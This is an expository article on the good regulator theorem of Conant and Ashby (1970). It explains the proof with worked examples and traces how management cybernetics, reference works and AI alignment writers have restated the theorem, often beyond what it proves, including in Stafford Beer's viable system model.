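# How the good regulator theorem has been cited in management cybernetics, biology, neuroscience and AI alignment

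## What Conant and Ashby proved, and what their title says

The good regulator theorem is a short mathematical result from cybernetics, the field that Norbert Wiener named in 1948 for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Conant and Ashby (1970) published it in a nine-page paper titled *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Roger Conant was an information engineer at the University of Illinois. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist who had already written two of the founding books of cybernetics. A regulator, in their sense, is anything that acts to hold some outcome steady while circumstances change, such as a control tower or the part of a cow's brain that keeps its blood warm. The physicist James Crutchfield wrote a commentary on the paper, *Requisite Complexity*, for the Santa Fe Institute's collection *Foundational Papers in Complexity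 Science*. He sees today's research on complex systems as a revival and extension of Wiener's project.

Writers on management, cell biology, neuroscience and AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend them to pursue) have since cited the theorem, often by its title alone. The title makes a much stronger claim than the theorem. Read literally, it covers every good regulator, and most readers will take "model" to mean something inside the regulator that represents the system and helps to predict it. Conant and Ashby proved that among the best possible regulators, in a precise sense of "best", there is always at least one whose action depends only on the state of the system. An argument can rely on the theorem for that result, but the title's stronger claim needs other support.

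### The setting

Suppose a caretaker heats a school hall. Each morning he reads the thermometer outside the door and sets the boiler. He can't control the weather, but he does his job well if the hall is equally warm at nine o'clock whatever the weather.

Conant and Ashby's formal version has the same ingredients. S is the set of states the system can be in (here, outdoor temperatures), with fixed probabilities p(S). R is the set of actions open to the regulator (boiler settings). A table of conditional probabilities, p(R|S), describes the regulator's behaviour completely by giving the probability of each action in each state. If the caretaker always picks setting 4 on a freezing morning, that entry is 1; if he tosses a coin between settings 4 and 5, each gets ½. A rule ψ then determines the outcome from the action and the state, Z = ψ(R,S), with no further chance involved.

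There remains the question of what counts as success. The paper opens with an older definition, from Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* of 1950, on which a regulator succeeds if it keeps the outcome inside a set of good events whatever the disturbance. Conant and Ashby's illustration is a hunter firing at a pheasant: the bird comes at different angles and the wind shifts, and the good events are those in which the shot hits. For the theorem itself they switch to the entropy of the outcome,

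H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. Entropy is 0 bits when one outcome is certain, 1 bit when two outcomes are equally likely, and higher as the probabilities spread out over more of them. An optimal regulator is one that makes H(Z) as low as it can be. Conant and Ashby chose entropy because it still works where one can classify outcomes but not measure them, as with the species of fish in a trawl. The price is that entropy takes no account of which outcome occurs. A hall at a steady 5 °C scores exactly as well as a hall at a steady 20 °C.

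The caretaker responds to the cold outside before it has cooled the hall. A colleague who relied on a thermometer in the hall would act only after the temperature there had started to drop. Conant (1969), in *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes*, called regulators like the caretaker cause-controlled and regulators like his colleague error-controlled. The 1970 paper illustrates the difference with a cow. A centre in the cow's brain increases heat production once the blood has cooled, but when someone drives icy air past the animal, its blood temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have registered the cold. Error control can never bring H(Z) to zero, because an error must occur before the regulator can correct it. From that point on, Conant and Ashby use "regulation" to mean cause-controlled regulation, though they add that much of what they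 say also holds for error control. This restriction is easy to miss, and it matters because the room thermostat, the device most people think of first, is error-controlled.

### The proof

The proof starts from any optimal regulator, that is, any table p(R|S) for which no other table gives a lower H(Z). Its main step is a lemma showing that if the regulator uses more than one action in some state, all those actions must lead to the same outcome in that state.

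Suppose they did not. In some state sⱼ the regulator sometimes uses an action that gives outcome z₁ and sometimes an action that gives a different outcome z₂. Let z₁ be whichever of the two is more probable overall (if they are equally probable, pick either). Now alter the table a little, so that in sⱼ the action leading to z₁ becomes slightly more frequent and the action leading to z₂ slightly less. The probability of z₁ rises by some small amount Δ, that of z₂ falls by the same Δ, and every other outcome keeps the probability it had. As Δ grows, the entropy changes at the rate

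log₂ [ (p(z₂) − Δ) / (p(z₁) + Δ) ],

which is negative, because the top of the fraction is smaller than the bottom. So the altered regulator has a lower H(Z) than the original. But the original was optimal, and nothing could beat it. The supposition was therefore wrong, and the lemma holds.

Since all the actions used in a given state lead to the same outcome, dropping all but one of them leaves the probabilities of the outcomes unchanged. Once this is done for every state, the table contains only ones and zeros, with a single action for each state. The table is then a function from states to actions, which Conant and Ashby write as a mapping h: S → R. They call the resulting regulator "the simplest optimal regulator", and the theorem is that its actions are related to the system's states by such a mapping.

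"Simplest" here means only "free of randomness". The proof also assumes, for convenience, that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes, but neither step depends on this. Conant and Ashby remark that p(S), which the proof treats as fixed, may drift slowly, in which case h has to change with it.

Conant and Ashby point out in their second comment on the theorem that it has a practical use, because anyone looking for the best regulator need only consider mappings from states to actions. With three states and three actions, there are 27 mappings, compared with infinitely many tables of probabilities. This is a sound and tidy result about decisions under full information, but it does not yet have much to do with models.

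### A worked example

Let the system have three equally likely states and the regulator three actions, with these outcomes:

| | r1 | r2 | r3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | a | b | a |
| s2 | b | a | c |
| s3 | c | a | b |

A regulator that ignores the state and picks its action at random makes all nine cells equally likely. Outcome a fills four of them, b three and c two, so H(Z) = (4/9) log₂(9/4) + (3/9) log₂ 3 + (2/9) log₂(9/2), or about 1.53 bits. The maximum for three outcomes is 1.58 bits, so this regulator barely constrains the outcome.

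The regulator does far better to use r2 in s2 and s3, where r2 gives a. Suppose that in s1 it tosses a fair coin to choose between r1 and r2. Then a has probability 5/6 and b has 1/6, and H(Z) is about 0.65 bits. The lemma shows that an optimal regulator never does this, because it never uses two actions with different outcomes in the same state. Making r1 more likely in s1 lowers the entropy, which reaches 0 when the regulator always uses r1 there.

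Suppose the coin in s1 now decides between r1 and r3. Both give a, so H(Z) is 0 bits and no regulator can do better. But the regulator has two possible actions in s1, so there is no mapping from states to actions, and by the paper's definition it is not a model of the system. Replacing the coin with the rule "always r1 in s1" creates a mapping, and hence a model. This changes neither the outcome nor what an onlooker could learn about the system by watching the regulator. With the coin or the rule, r2 means that the state is s2 or s3, and any other action means s1, so the action carries 0.92 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the state. In this example, whether the regulator counts as a model under the theorem does not depend on how much information its actions carry about the system.

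The same table contains another optimal regulator, which uses r2 in s1, r1 in s2 and r3 in s3. It gives b every time, again with 0 bits of entropy, and here each action belongs to exactly one state, so that the onlooker can read the state off the action. (It also shows that the convenience assumption can fail, since "always a" and "always b" are two different distributions with the same minimal entropy.)

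If r1 is changed to give a in all three states and the rest of the table stays the same, a regulator that always uses r1 is optimal. It needs no information about the system, so a lever stuck at r1 would do. But "r1 in every state" is a constant mapping, so the stuck lever meets the theorem's condition and counts as a model of the system. Using r3 in s1, r1 in s2 and r2 in s3 also gives a every time, and it reveals the state exactly. Conant and Ashby's idea of simplicity favours neither regulator, because neither involves chance. The theorem's condition therefore cannot be what most people mean by having a model, since the stuck lever meets it as well as the one-to-one correspondence does.

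### From "mapping" to "model"

The proof does not use the word "model". Conant and Ashby introduce the word through a definition, and they acknowledge how much freedom they had in choosing it. They consider a series of examples, from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, through a relief model of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, to a subway map on which only the connections are right, and find no natural boundary between model and non-model. They find that the mathematical term "isomorphism" has just as many versions. They admit that one could make "practically any assertion one likes (such as that in our title)" true by adjusting the definitions.

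The versions they list differ in ways that matter for everything later writers have wanted from the theorem. A demanding one comes from Hartmanis and Stearns's 1966 book on sequential machines. It compares two machines from the inside. Write δ for the rule that gives the first machine's next internal state, and δ′ for the second's. The second machine is a homomorphism of the first (a structure-preserving image, which may merge distinct states into one) only if there are mappings h₁ of states and h₂ of inputs such that

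h₁[δ(s, i)] = δ′[h₁(s), h₂(i)],

with a similar condition on the outputs. Whatever the first machine does next, the second does the corresponding thing. A much weaker version treats both machines as black boxes: it ignores their internal states and compares only what goes in with what comes out.

The theorem uses a black-box relation. Let σ(i) be what the system does on input i, and ρ(i) what the regulator does on the same input. The regulator is a model of the system if there is a mapping h such that ρ(i) = h[σ(i)] for every i. Conant and Ashby put this more loosely, saying that the regulator's actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping h". They call this a type of isomorphism, but their own earlier definition requires an isomorphism to be one-to-one, and h need not be, as the worked example shows. Later they write more carefully of a "homo- or isomorphism".

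The stronger reading of the theorem comes from the paper itself. In their abstract, Conant and Ashby write that any regulator "maximally both successful and simple must be isomorphic with the system being regulated", and that making a model is thus necessary. In their discussion, they say the theorem changes the status of model-making "from optional to compulsory", and they extend the conclusion to the brain. But directly after the proof they take back much of this, noting that some regulators are just as successful as the simplest ones and are not models of their systems, though all of these are "unnecessarily complex". The abstract and discussion acknowledge the qualifications only in parentheses, which refer readers to the text for the exact assumptions. Critics have faulted the paper for this, and Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, summarizes their complaint as loose definitions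 of "model" and "goodness" and a proof that does not clearly establish the headline claim.

### Five ways a citation can go beyond the proof

The gap between the title and the proof is really several gaps, and an argument may fall into one of them and avoid the rest. An author who cites the theorem can overstep it in any of these ways:

1. By moving from the simplest optimal regulators to every good one. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that the theorem makes models only of those good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. There is a further slip in the word "good", because the lemma needs a regulator that sits exactly at the minimum of H(Z). Take the first table above, and a regulator that uses r2 in s2 and s3, and in s1 uses r1 ninety-nine times in a hundred and r2 once. It leaves about 0.03 bits of entropy. Any engineer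 would call that good, and the theorem does not apply to it. Few people who cite the theorem about an animal or a firm have shown that the animal or the firm is at an exact optimum.

2. By moving from actions that are a function of the system's states to a representation inside the regulator. Suppose the caretaker works from a card on the boiler-room wall, with a setting for each outdoor temperature. He follows it without a thought about heat, and his actions are a perfect function of the weather. The black-box definition asks for no more. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a researcher in AI alignment, puts the matter in terms of equivalence: the simplest optimal regulator behaves like one that first reconstructs the state of the system and then chooses its action from that, but it does not follow that any reconstruction goes on inside it. Virgo and colleagues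 use a distinction between "being a model" and "having a model", where having one means that the regulator's states encode something like beliefs about its surroundings. The 1970 proof is about being a model, and in a weak sense even of that.

3. By moving from a regulator whose actions may depend on the full state to one that has to infer hidden states. The proof lets p(R|S) take any values at all, which amounts to assuming that the regulator has the state of the system in full view. Wentworth objects that Conant and Ashby introduce one problem, in which the regulator acts on some input, and then without notice solve an easier one. The difference shows up in the first table as soon as a sensor reports s1 and s2 alike: no regulator that relies on it can bring H(Z) below 0.92 bits. If the sensor is noisy as well, the same state can produce different readings on different days and so different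 actions, and the action may no longer be a function of the state. Brains and robots are mostly in this position. It is also where a model would be most useful, since acting well then means judging what is probably going on out of sight, and the proof assumes that difficulty away.

4. By moving from a correspondence of states to a model of dynamics or causes. S is a list of events with probabilities attached. It has no order in time, and nothing in the proof concerns how one state leads to the next. The caretaker's card is again a fair picture of what the theorem delivers: it has a setting for each temperature and nothing about how heat escapes from the hall. If builders insulate the roof, the rule ψ changes and the card is worthless, whereas someone who understood the heat flow could work out a new one. Conant and Ashby had a definition to hand that would have carried the system's transitions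 over into the regulator, the one from Hartmanis and Stearns, and the theorem does not use it. Control theory does have a result about dynamics, the internal model principle, on which, under stated conditions, a controller must contain a working copy of whatever generates the disturbance; but as Ruffini makes clear, it is a different theorem with different hypotheses.

5. By moving from a description of finished regulators to advice on how to build or learn one. Conant and Ashby give the advice themselves. The designer of a regulator for airport traffic who wonders how to start may now, they write, answer: "A model will be needed; let's build one." The proof, however, compares completed tables of probabilities and has nothing in it about how anyone arrives at them. In the worked example one could try all 27 mappings, keep whichever left the least entropy, and finish with an optimal regulator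 without ever having written down the table of outcomes. Virgo and colleagues likewise decline to draw the design lesson from their own, more general theorem, since it applies even to a doorstop, which holds its door open without any internal states to speak of. Conant and Ashby do have an answer ready for the case of trial and error: the model need not be explicit, and may simply have developed as the regulator improved. But on that understanding "build a model" means no more than "end up with a good regulator", and the designer at the airport is no wiser about where to begin.

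## How reference works and commentators restated the theorem

The 1970 paper is hard to learn from. Alfred Harwood, in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, posted on the forum LessWrong, complains of the paper's misleading claims, odd notation and jargon. He also found no explanation in control theory textbooks, though he admits that his search was not exhaustive. Readers who want to know what Conant and Ashby showed are therefore likely to turn to a dictionary or an encyclopaedia, where compilers have reduced the result to a sentence or two and changed the wording as they passed it on.

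### From "be" to "be or contain"

Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, compiled *A Dictionary of Cybernetics* and circulated it as an unpublished report dated 2 February 1986. He calls the theorem the "law of required model-regulator identity" and writes that every good regulator "must be or contain" a model of its system. He puts the sentence in quotation marks and credits it to Conant and Ashby, but their title has only "must be".

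His explanation departs further from the proof. He writes that any regulator able to confine a system's fluctuations must have enough variety and must also "be or have a homomorphic representation" of the system. "Homomorphic" improves on the "isomorphic" of the 1970 abstract, since the mapping in the theorem may merge states. But he drops both "simplest" and "optimal", so his claim covers every regulator that works. Unlike Conant and Ashby's wording, Krippendorff's excludes the regulator that reached 0 bits while tossing a coin in s1, unless one supposes that it has a representation hidden inside. By adding "or have", he also moves from a correspondence that an onlooker could find to a representation that the regulator has.

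Krippendorff calls the law a stronger version of Ashby's law of requisite variety, which requires a regulator to have at least as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances. In the entry for Ashby's law, he describes the newer law as "more general". A stronger version ought to imply the original, but the 1970 theorem sets no minimum number of actions, and the lever stuck at r1 satisfied it with only one.

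The dictionary's cross-references take the reader further still from the proof, from a correspondence of states to a model of dynamics. Krippendorff defines a model as a system that stands for or represents another, usually more comprehensive one. One of his four kinds is the behavioural model, which behaves in a way that corresponds to the behaviour of the system modelled. His examples are a computer simulation of an economy and the model of a plane built into an automatic pilot. He defines behaviour as a succession of states. On these definitions, a behavioural model must correspond to its system over time, whereas the theorem does not involve a succession of states.

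The wording "must be (contain) a model" comes from the American Society for Cybernetics' *The ASC Glossary*, which is undated and credits the law to "Conant and Ashby, 1982", twelve years after the paper appeared. The brackets suggest that being a model just means containing one, whereas Krippendorff's "or" keeps the two claims separate. The glossary offers three definitions of a model: a set of propositions or equations that describes some part of our experience in simplified form, an object or process that shares crucial properties with an original but is easier to handle, and a device for predicting the consequences of a course of action. None of them is a mapping from states to actions. A separate entry, "model of the world", covers the information that an animal or robot has stored about its surroundings and uses to deal with them. This is the internal-model reading in full, and anyone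 who looks up what a regulator might "contain" will find the entry a natural fit.

In the 1990s the society agreed to have its glossary and Krippendorff's dictionary merged into a web dictionary at the Principia Cybernetica Web, an online encyclopaedia hosted by a university in Brussels. The site's entry *Law of Regulatory Models* combines the two versions of the theorem. The editors took the heading and the sentence with the brackets from the glossary, then added Krippendorff's name for the law and his explanation. The entry has no proof, no definition of a good regulator and no mention of simplicity.

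### Why "contain" is a different claim

An observer can tell whether a regulator is a model, in the theorem's sense, by watching what it does in each state of the system. To show that it contains a model, the observer would have to look inside for a component that corresponds to the system and that the rest of the regulator uses. Damage to that component would then have to impair regulation in a way that fits the component's supposed function. The theorem gives biologists no reason to look for such a component, but a restatement that uses the word "contain" does.

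Neither claim implies the other. The stuck lever is a model by the theorem's definition, but it contains nothing. In the reverse case, suppose the school caretaker has a computer that accurately simulates the hall and its heating. The simulation shows that the two lowest boiler settings leave the hall equally warm on mild mornings, so he tosses a coin between them. He is using a model in the ordinary sense of the word. But his actions are no longer a function of the weather, so by the 1970 definition he is not a model of it, either alone or together with his computer.

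"Must be or contain" is safer than "must be", because it is true whenever "must be" is true. But shortening it to "must contain" makes a claim that does not follow from "must be".

### Wikipedia's correction

An earlier version of Wikipedia's *Good regulator theorem* gave the 1970 title and then stated that, "more accurately", every good regulator must contain a model of the system. By June 2025, the wording was "contain or have access to". Both versions also correctly state that a regulator which is maximally simple among the optimal ones must behave as an image of the system under a homomorphism, and both note that Conant and Ashby sometimes write "isomorphic" for a mapping that is only a homomorphism. The proof does not support the claim presented as a correction, which covers every good regulator and puts a representation inside it.

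"Have access to" covers a model kept outside the regulator, such as the caretaker's card on the boiler-room wall. It is a weaker claim than "contain", and perhaps so weak that it says little. Every system is isomorphic to itself, so if isomorphism is enough to make something a model, a regulator that can observe the system already has access to a model of it.

Other parts of the June 2025 article depart further from the proof. Wikipedia's editors take the main point of the paper's first diagram to be that a regulator must "conceive of all variables" in the system to avoid errors. The diagram, which follows Sommerhoff's scheme, has arrows from the disturbances to the regulator and the system, and from those two to the outcome. Conant and Ashby ask readers to take the arrows as "merely suggestive" for the moment, and they note after the theorem that the proof avoids all mention of the regulator's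 inputs. The proof therefore can't show what a regulator must take in or conceive of.

The editors also describe the internal model principle as the good regulator theorem restricted to systems governed by ordinary differential equations. This mistakenly credits the theorem with a conclusion about dynamics that the control theorists Francis and Wonham had to prove separately.

The article is inconsistent about learning. Its editors repeat, almost word for word, the 1970 abstract's claim that a successful brain must learn by forming a model of its environment, which is a claim about how a regulator becomes good. A few lines later they note, correctly, that the theorem does not explain what it takes to become a good regulator. They do warn readers that the proof may not fully support the paper's title, citing a blog post by John Baez.

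### Explainers and commentators

Baez, a mathematical physicist, published the post on his blog *Azimuth* on 27 January 2016. By his own account he got stuck on the paper, and he ends by guessing what its core might be. Harwood thinks the post is quite good but finds that Baez is mostly trying to work out what the paper means rather than explaining it. The proof is sound, as the lemma shows, but Baez's difficulty shows how hard it is to get from the paper's title to a precise claim. He called the post *The Internal Model Principle*, which may not help readers who come to the subject through Wikipedia.

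The best explanation Harwood could find was Daniel Scholten's *A Primer for Conant and Ashby's Good-Regulator Theorem*, which Harwood calls nice but verbose. The primer runs to 44 pages, for an argument that fills about one page of the original paper, and the website that first hosted it no longer exists. Harwood also found a request for a rigorous proof that had gone unanswered for five years on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

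Harwood's own explainer uses a thermostat as its standard example. His thermostat measures random changes in the outside temperature, so, like the caretaker, it illustrates cause control, the subject of the theorem. The example is fair as long as the reader doesn't picture an ordinary household thermostat, which is error-controlled. The Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment, has a short wiki entry called *Good Regulator Theorems*. Its contributors are equally careful, writing that the theorem "supposedly proves" the sentence in the original paper's title and adding that this informal description has problems.

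Unlike the explainers, Crutchfield sets out in his Santa Fe Institute commentary to update the 1970 paper with later work in nonlinear dynamics, information theory and computational mechanics, his own field, which studies how processes store and transform information. These subjects deal largely with systems that unfold in time, so his commentary covers what the theorem leaves out. He is also less optimistic than Conant and Ashby about design. He thinks the main lesson of twentieth-century mathematics and physics is that prediction, mechanistic understanding and design are inherently difficult, and he gives chaos and self-organisation as examples. In a chaotic system, small errors in the measured state grow until a forecast is useless, even if the equations are exact. A designer who followed Conant and Ashby's advice to start by building a model could therefore model such a system faithfully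 and still be unable to predict its behaviour far ahead.

One reader of Harwood's post remarked that it would be sad if a lot of work cited the theorem because people had believed the title without checking the proof. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens, or how the paper's citations divide between fields. Citation totals circulate online without a date or the name of an index, so they can't be used to measure the theorem's spread.

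### A case from 2026

Even an author who knows the exact theorem can end up relying on the slogan. In *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), Max Zhuravlev, an independent researcher, wants to use the theorem in cosmology. He starts from Stephen Wolfram's proposal that space is a hypergraph, a network whose links can each join more than two nodes, and that rules rewrite this network step by step. He defines an observer as a part of the network that has access to the rest only through the links crossing its boundary. An observer counts as persistent if it keeps its average prediction error about that boundary as low as possible. The error at each moment is the surprise, −log p, where p is the probability the observer had assigned to what happened.

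Zhuravlev introduces the theorem as asserting that "effective controllers must internally model their environment". He then states it precisely, including the terms "maximally simple", "optimal" and "homomorphic image". Because the theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the system, which his observers lack, he turns to a newer theorem by Virgo and colleagues. Under that theorem, an outsider can interpret any agent that performs a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment. Zhuravlev says that such a model is the outsider's interpretation and not "an intrinsic representation". He therefore concludes formally only that persistent observers can be interpreted as maintaining internal models.

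Elsewhere Zhuravlev is less cautious. He writes in his abstract that the theorem requires observers to maintain internal models, and he opens the section after the formal conclusion by treating it as established that they must model their environment. He needs this stronger claim because he wants to show that observers learn by one particular rule, natural gradient descent, which reduces error in a way that does not depend on how one labels the adjustable parameters. The rule requires a model with such parameters and a measure of how badly it predicts, and an outsider's interpretation supplies neither. Zhuravlev introduces both in his definitions, where he defines prediction error for an observer "with internal model" and a set of parameters, so he assumes from the start the model that the theorem is meant to establish.

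His translation of the 1970 setting also has a flaw. He treats prediction error as the outcome Z, so the regulator's task is to minimise the entropy of the error, but persistence, as he defines it, concerns the average error. Zhuravlev argues that lowering the average concentrates the errors, which he calls consistent with Conant and Ashby's objective. However, lowering the average can raise the entropy. Suppose the boundary has two possible states and is in the first 90% of the time. An observer that knows nothing gives each state a probability of ½, so its error, measured as surprise, is always exactly 1 bit. Like the hall at a steady 5 °C, this observer has an outcome with an entropy of 0, which makes it a perfect regulator by Conant and Ashby's measure. An observer that knows the odds has a surprise of 0.15 bits nine times in ten and 3.32 bits the rest of the time. Its average error is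 lower, at 0.47 bits, but the entropy of its error is higher, also at 0.47 bits.

The theorem by Virgo and colleagues does not raise this difficulty for Zhuravlev, because it requires only that the agent perform a regulation task and does not involve entropy. But it also applies to a doorstop, which does not learn by natural gradient descent or any other rule.

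## Management cybernetics: Stafford Beer's viable system model

Management cybernetics is the study of control and communication in firms, public services and governments. Its best-known product is the viable system model, which the British consultant Stafford Beer developed over about thirty years. Beer called a system viable if it can exist independently, as a human body, a firm or a state can. He held that every such system regulates itself through the same five subsystems.

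Later writers in this tradition, above all Markus Schwaninger of the University of St Gallen, cite the good regulator theorem to prove that managers need good models, and their claim depends heavily on it. Beer's own model had a different starting point.

### The five subsystems

In *The Viable System Model*, Beer (1989) recalls that the idea began in the army. In 1947 and 1948 he was the psychologist in charge of an experimental unit of 180 illiterate young soldiers. Twenty of them were replaced every fortnight, yet visitors found the unit extraordinary as an organic whole. Beer came to suspect that the same patterns of regulation recur in a person, a group and an organisation, and he continued to look for them in the steel industry.

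In *The Falcondale Collection*, Beer explained the model to a small group at a hotel in Lampeter, Wales. He added one subsystem at a time, asking at each step what would go wrong without the next. System One consists of the parts that do what the organisation is there to do, such as the classes in a school or the departments in a steelworks that turn ore into finished product. Each part has its own managers, who need freedom to deal with their own work and customers. But parts that pursue their own goals soon clash. For example, the head of one steelworks department wants a steady ten tonnes of steel an hour, while the department that supplies him would rather send it all on Friday afternoon.

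System Two damps such clashes without giving orders. Beer's example is the school timetable. He said that without one, five hundred people might try to get into the same room, and that he had never met a teacher who felt victimised by the timetable.

System Three manages what Beer calls the "inside and now". Its managers have an overall view that no single department has, so they can move resources between departments. They may close a profitable one if the money would earn more elsewhere. They also order audits to inspect the work directly, through a channel Beer calls Three Star.

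An organisation can do all this well and still fail if it misses changes outside it. Beer liked the example of a buggy-whip manufacturer who improves his machinery and leather and cuts his costs, but can't understand why he is making a loss because he hasn't noticed that cars are replacing horse-drawn buggies. System Four deals with the "outside and then" through market research, development and corporate planning. System Five oversees the balance between Three and Four, since time and talent spent on the future are not available for today's work. It also decides what the organisation is. It can be hard to say who belongs to System Five. When Beer worked for the Chilean government, he thought it was President Salvador Allende, until Allende told him in 1972 that it was the people.

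The five systems are functions rather than jobs. In the appendix to *Diagnosing the System* (1985), Beer warns readers not to treat them as boxes on an organisation chart, because senior managers are all involved in Systems Three, Four and Five.

The same structure repeats at every level, which Beer calls recursion. A class is a viable system within a school, the school within secondary education, and secondary education within a country's education system. Each has its own Systems One to Five, however modest. Beer told his audience that in a Lancashire weaving shed, System Four is the boss, who occasionally has a good idea.

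Beer diagnoses an organisation's problems by looking for a missing or weak function. Without a System Four, for instance, the people in System Five tend to return to the daily problems they know best, since most of them rose through System Three. Beer compares such an organisation to a decerebrate cat, which kicks when prodded but can't plan.

### The law of requisite variety

Ashby's law of requisite variety applies to all five subsystems, and Beer thought it was as central to management science as Newton's laws are to physics. Variety is the number of distinguishable states something can be in. The law limits what a regulator can achieve with a given number of responses.

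Suppose one to six surplus wagons of steel arrive at a rolling mill every morning, with each number equally likely. The manager can send some of them to a depot, and he wants the number left in the yard to vary as little as possible.

| Responses open to the manager | Wagons he can send away | Wagons left, if he chooses well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 |
| 2 | 0 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 |
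| 3 | 0, 2 or 4 | 1 or 2 |
| 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 1 |

Writing V for variety, S for the deliveries, R for the responses and Z for the outcomes, the law is

V(Z) ≥ V(S) / V(R),

so that three responses to six sizes of delivery leave at least two outcomes. The formula holds as long as no single response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. The yard meets this condition, because sending away two wagons leaves a different number (or a different shortage) for each size of delivery. The system with the stuck lever, where a single response was enough, did not meet it.

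The law concerns how many responses a regulator has, whereas the 1970 theorem concerns how it uses them. A manager who picks among the three responses at random has the requisite variety but hardly any control. The best rule is to send away none when one or two wagons arrive, two when three or four arrive, and four when five or six arrive. This leaves one or two wagons with equal probability, an outcome entropy of 1 bit, which is lower than under any other rule. The rule maps states to actions, so by the 1970 definition the manager is a model of the deliveries, even if he has no idea why they vary.

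Beer concluded that managers who lack variety can either reduce the variety that reaches them or amplify their own. His favourite example of an amplifier was the rule of the road. "Keep to the left" is one short instruction, but it regulates an enormous number of encounters between drivers. He thought a lack of such amplifiers explained why tax law could not keep up with tax evasion, and why three men with a planning board and no computers could not schedule a steelworks. Some people objected that Ashby's law was a tautology. Beer replied that "all mathematics is either tautologous or wrong", and asked why managers kept acting as if the law were false if it was so obvious.

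Beer and Ashby disagreed about how widely the law applies. Ashby applied it to the channels that carry information and readily agreed that it also covers the points where information crosses a boundary, but he was not convinced that one could directly compare two blocks of variety, such as a market and the firm that serves it. Beer answered with an example from psychiatry, Ashby's own profession. Psychiatrists have a vast number of names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments, so they must give the same treatment to patients with many different diagnoses, just as many states share one action in the wagon yard.

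### Whether Beer's model rests on the theorem

Beer dates the viable system model to the early 1950s and says he devised it from the start as a set of interlocking homeostats. Ashby's original homeostat was a machine whose linked units kept adjusting until they settled. In Beer's diagrams, a homeostat is a loop through which two parts, such as an industrial operation and its market, hold each other in balance. By about 1960 he had published the basis of the approach, including a mathematical model of the brain that he had mapped onto a company making steel rods. The journal received Conant and Ashby's paper on 3 June 1970, so the theorem cannot have been a premise of the model as Beer first conceived it.

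The good regulator theorem could have become a source for Beer's model later, since his main books on the model came out after 1970, but there is little sign that it did. In *Brain of the Firm* (1972, second edition 1981), Beer's list of the works he refers to in the text includes Ashby's *Design for a Brain* but not Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper. The paper is also missing from the separate references for the chapters on Chile, and the glossary has entries for variety, feedback and homeostasis but none for "model".

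Beer rebuilt the model from first principles in the companion volume, *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979). His published list of its rules consists of two aphorisms, four principles, three axioms, a law and one theorem, which concerns recursion. The list does not show whether he mentions Conant and Ashby elsewhere in the book. He does not cite them in *The Viable System Model*, where he describes the model's origins at length, or in the appendix to *Diagnosing the System*. In the Falcondale session, he introduces Systems Two to Five without using the good regulator theorem.

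Beer does not use the theorem in any of these places to argue that management must contain a model of the organisation or of itself. He does give System Four a task of that kind. On the main chart of *Diagnosing the System*, he labels it "self-reference" and "simulation", which suggests that the people who plan for the future should be able to try out changes on some picture of the organisation. The buggy-whip maker, for example, needed some idea of what his workshop could do and where demand was going before he could decide what to make next.

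The theorem adds little to that reason, because it takes the list of possible states and their probabilities as given. System Four exists because managers cannot rely on the list, which for the whip-maker did not include a street full of cars, or on the probabilities.

Beer's thinking resembles the theorem because both go back to Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology*. Beer takes from it the "coenetic" variable (from the Greek for "common"), which disturbs a system's circumstances and also evokes the response that compensates for the disturbance. For the school caretaker, this variable is the weather. This arrangement is the cause control described in the 1970 paper. So the theorem is at best later support for Beer's model, and it supports only the point that a manager's responses should depend on circumstances in a regular way.

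### What Beer meant by a model

Beer's own theory of models is stricter than the 1970 definition. Critics called his comparison of a firm to a brain a mere analogy, and he needed the theory to rebut them. On his account, people often begin with a simile and work up to an analogy. The comparison becomes scientific when someone describes each system rigorously, keeping only selected features, and finds the same relationship in both. Newton's apple and the objects that Galileo supposedly dropped from the tower of Pisa have little in common except the way they fall, and that common behaviour gives a model of gravitation. Each system's description is a homomorphic mapping because it merges many things, such as all falling apples, into one.

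Beer's condition for such a mapping f is

f(a₁ + a₂) = f(a₁) + f(a₂),

so that adding two elements and then mapping the sum gives the same result as mapping them first and adding afterwards. His example is a works with three shifts. Managers who cost production as if all the shifts behaved alike need handle only a third of the elements they know about, but they can't work back from the result to find out what the night shift did. Beer accepts the loss as long as they choose it deliberately and remember it.

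The theorem has no equivalent of the plus sign in this condition, so any rule that assigns an action to each state qualifies as a model under the theorem. By Beer's standard, the wagon manager's rule is hardly a model.

Beer also recalls Ashby's remark that the Rock of Gibraltar is a good model of the brain if one cares only about extension in space and time. Any system maps onto any other under some transformation. If so, it is uninformative to say only that managers need a model, because any physical object would qualify as a model of the firm. The model has to keep the features that matter for the manager's decisions.

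Suppose a clerk at the wagon yard reports each delivery as small (one or two wagons), medium (three or four) or large (five or six). His report merges only states that call for the same action, so the manager loses nothing by relying on it. A second clerk reports only whether there are more than three wagons. Now the same three responses leave at least four possible numbers of wagons in the yard, and the lowest attainable entropy rises from 1 bit to about 1.92 bits. Both reports are simplified images of the deliveries, so the word "model" gives the manager no basis for choosing between them.

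Beer thought the more serious loss could happen before anyone starts to model, because people recognise only part of what goes on in a large system and can't say what they have missed. If they have missed what matters, accurate predictions about the rest may be of little use. He therefore insisted that operational research (the scientific study of how organisations work) is above all an empirical science, and he dismissed mathematical models devised without observing the organisation.

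### "No better than its model"

Schwaninger made the theorem a foundation of management theory. The second chapter of his *Intelligent Organizations* has a section on Ashby's law followed by one titled "The Conant-Ashby Theorem: Models are Crucial". In *Model‐based management (MBM)*, Schwaninger (2010) then proposed a research agenda on the models managers use. He called model-based management a "vital prerequisite for organizational viability" in the subtitle.

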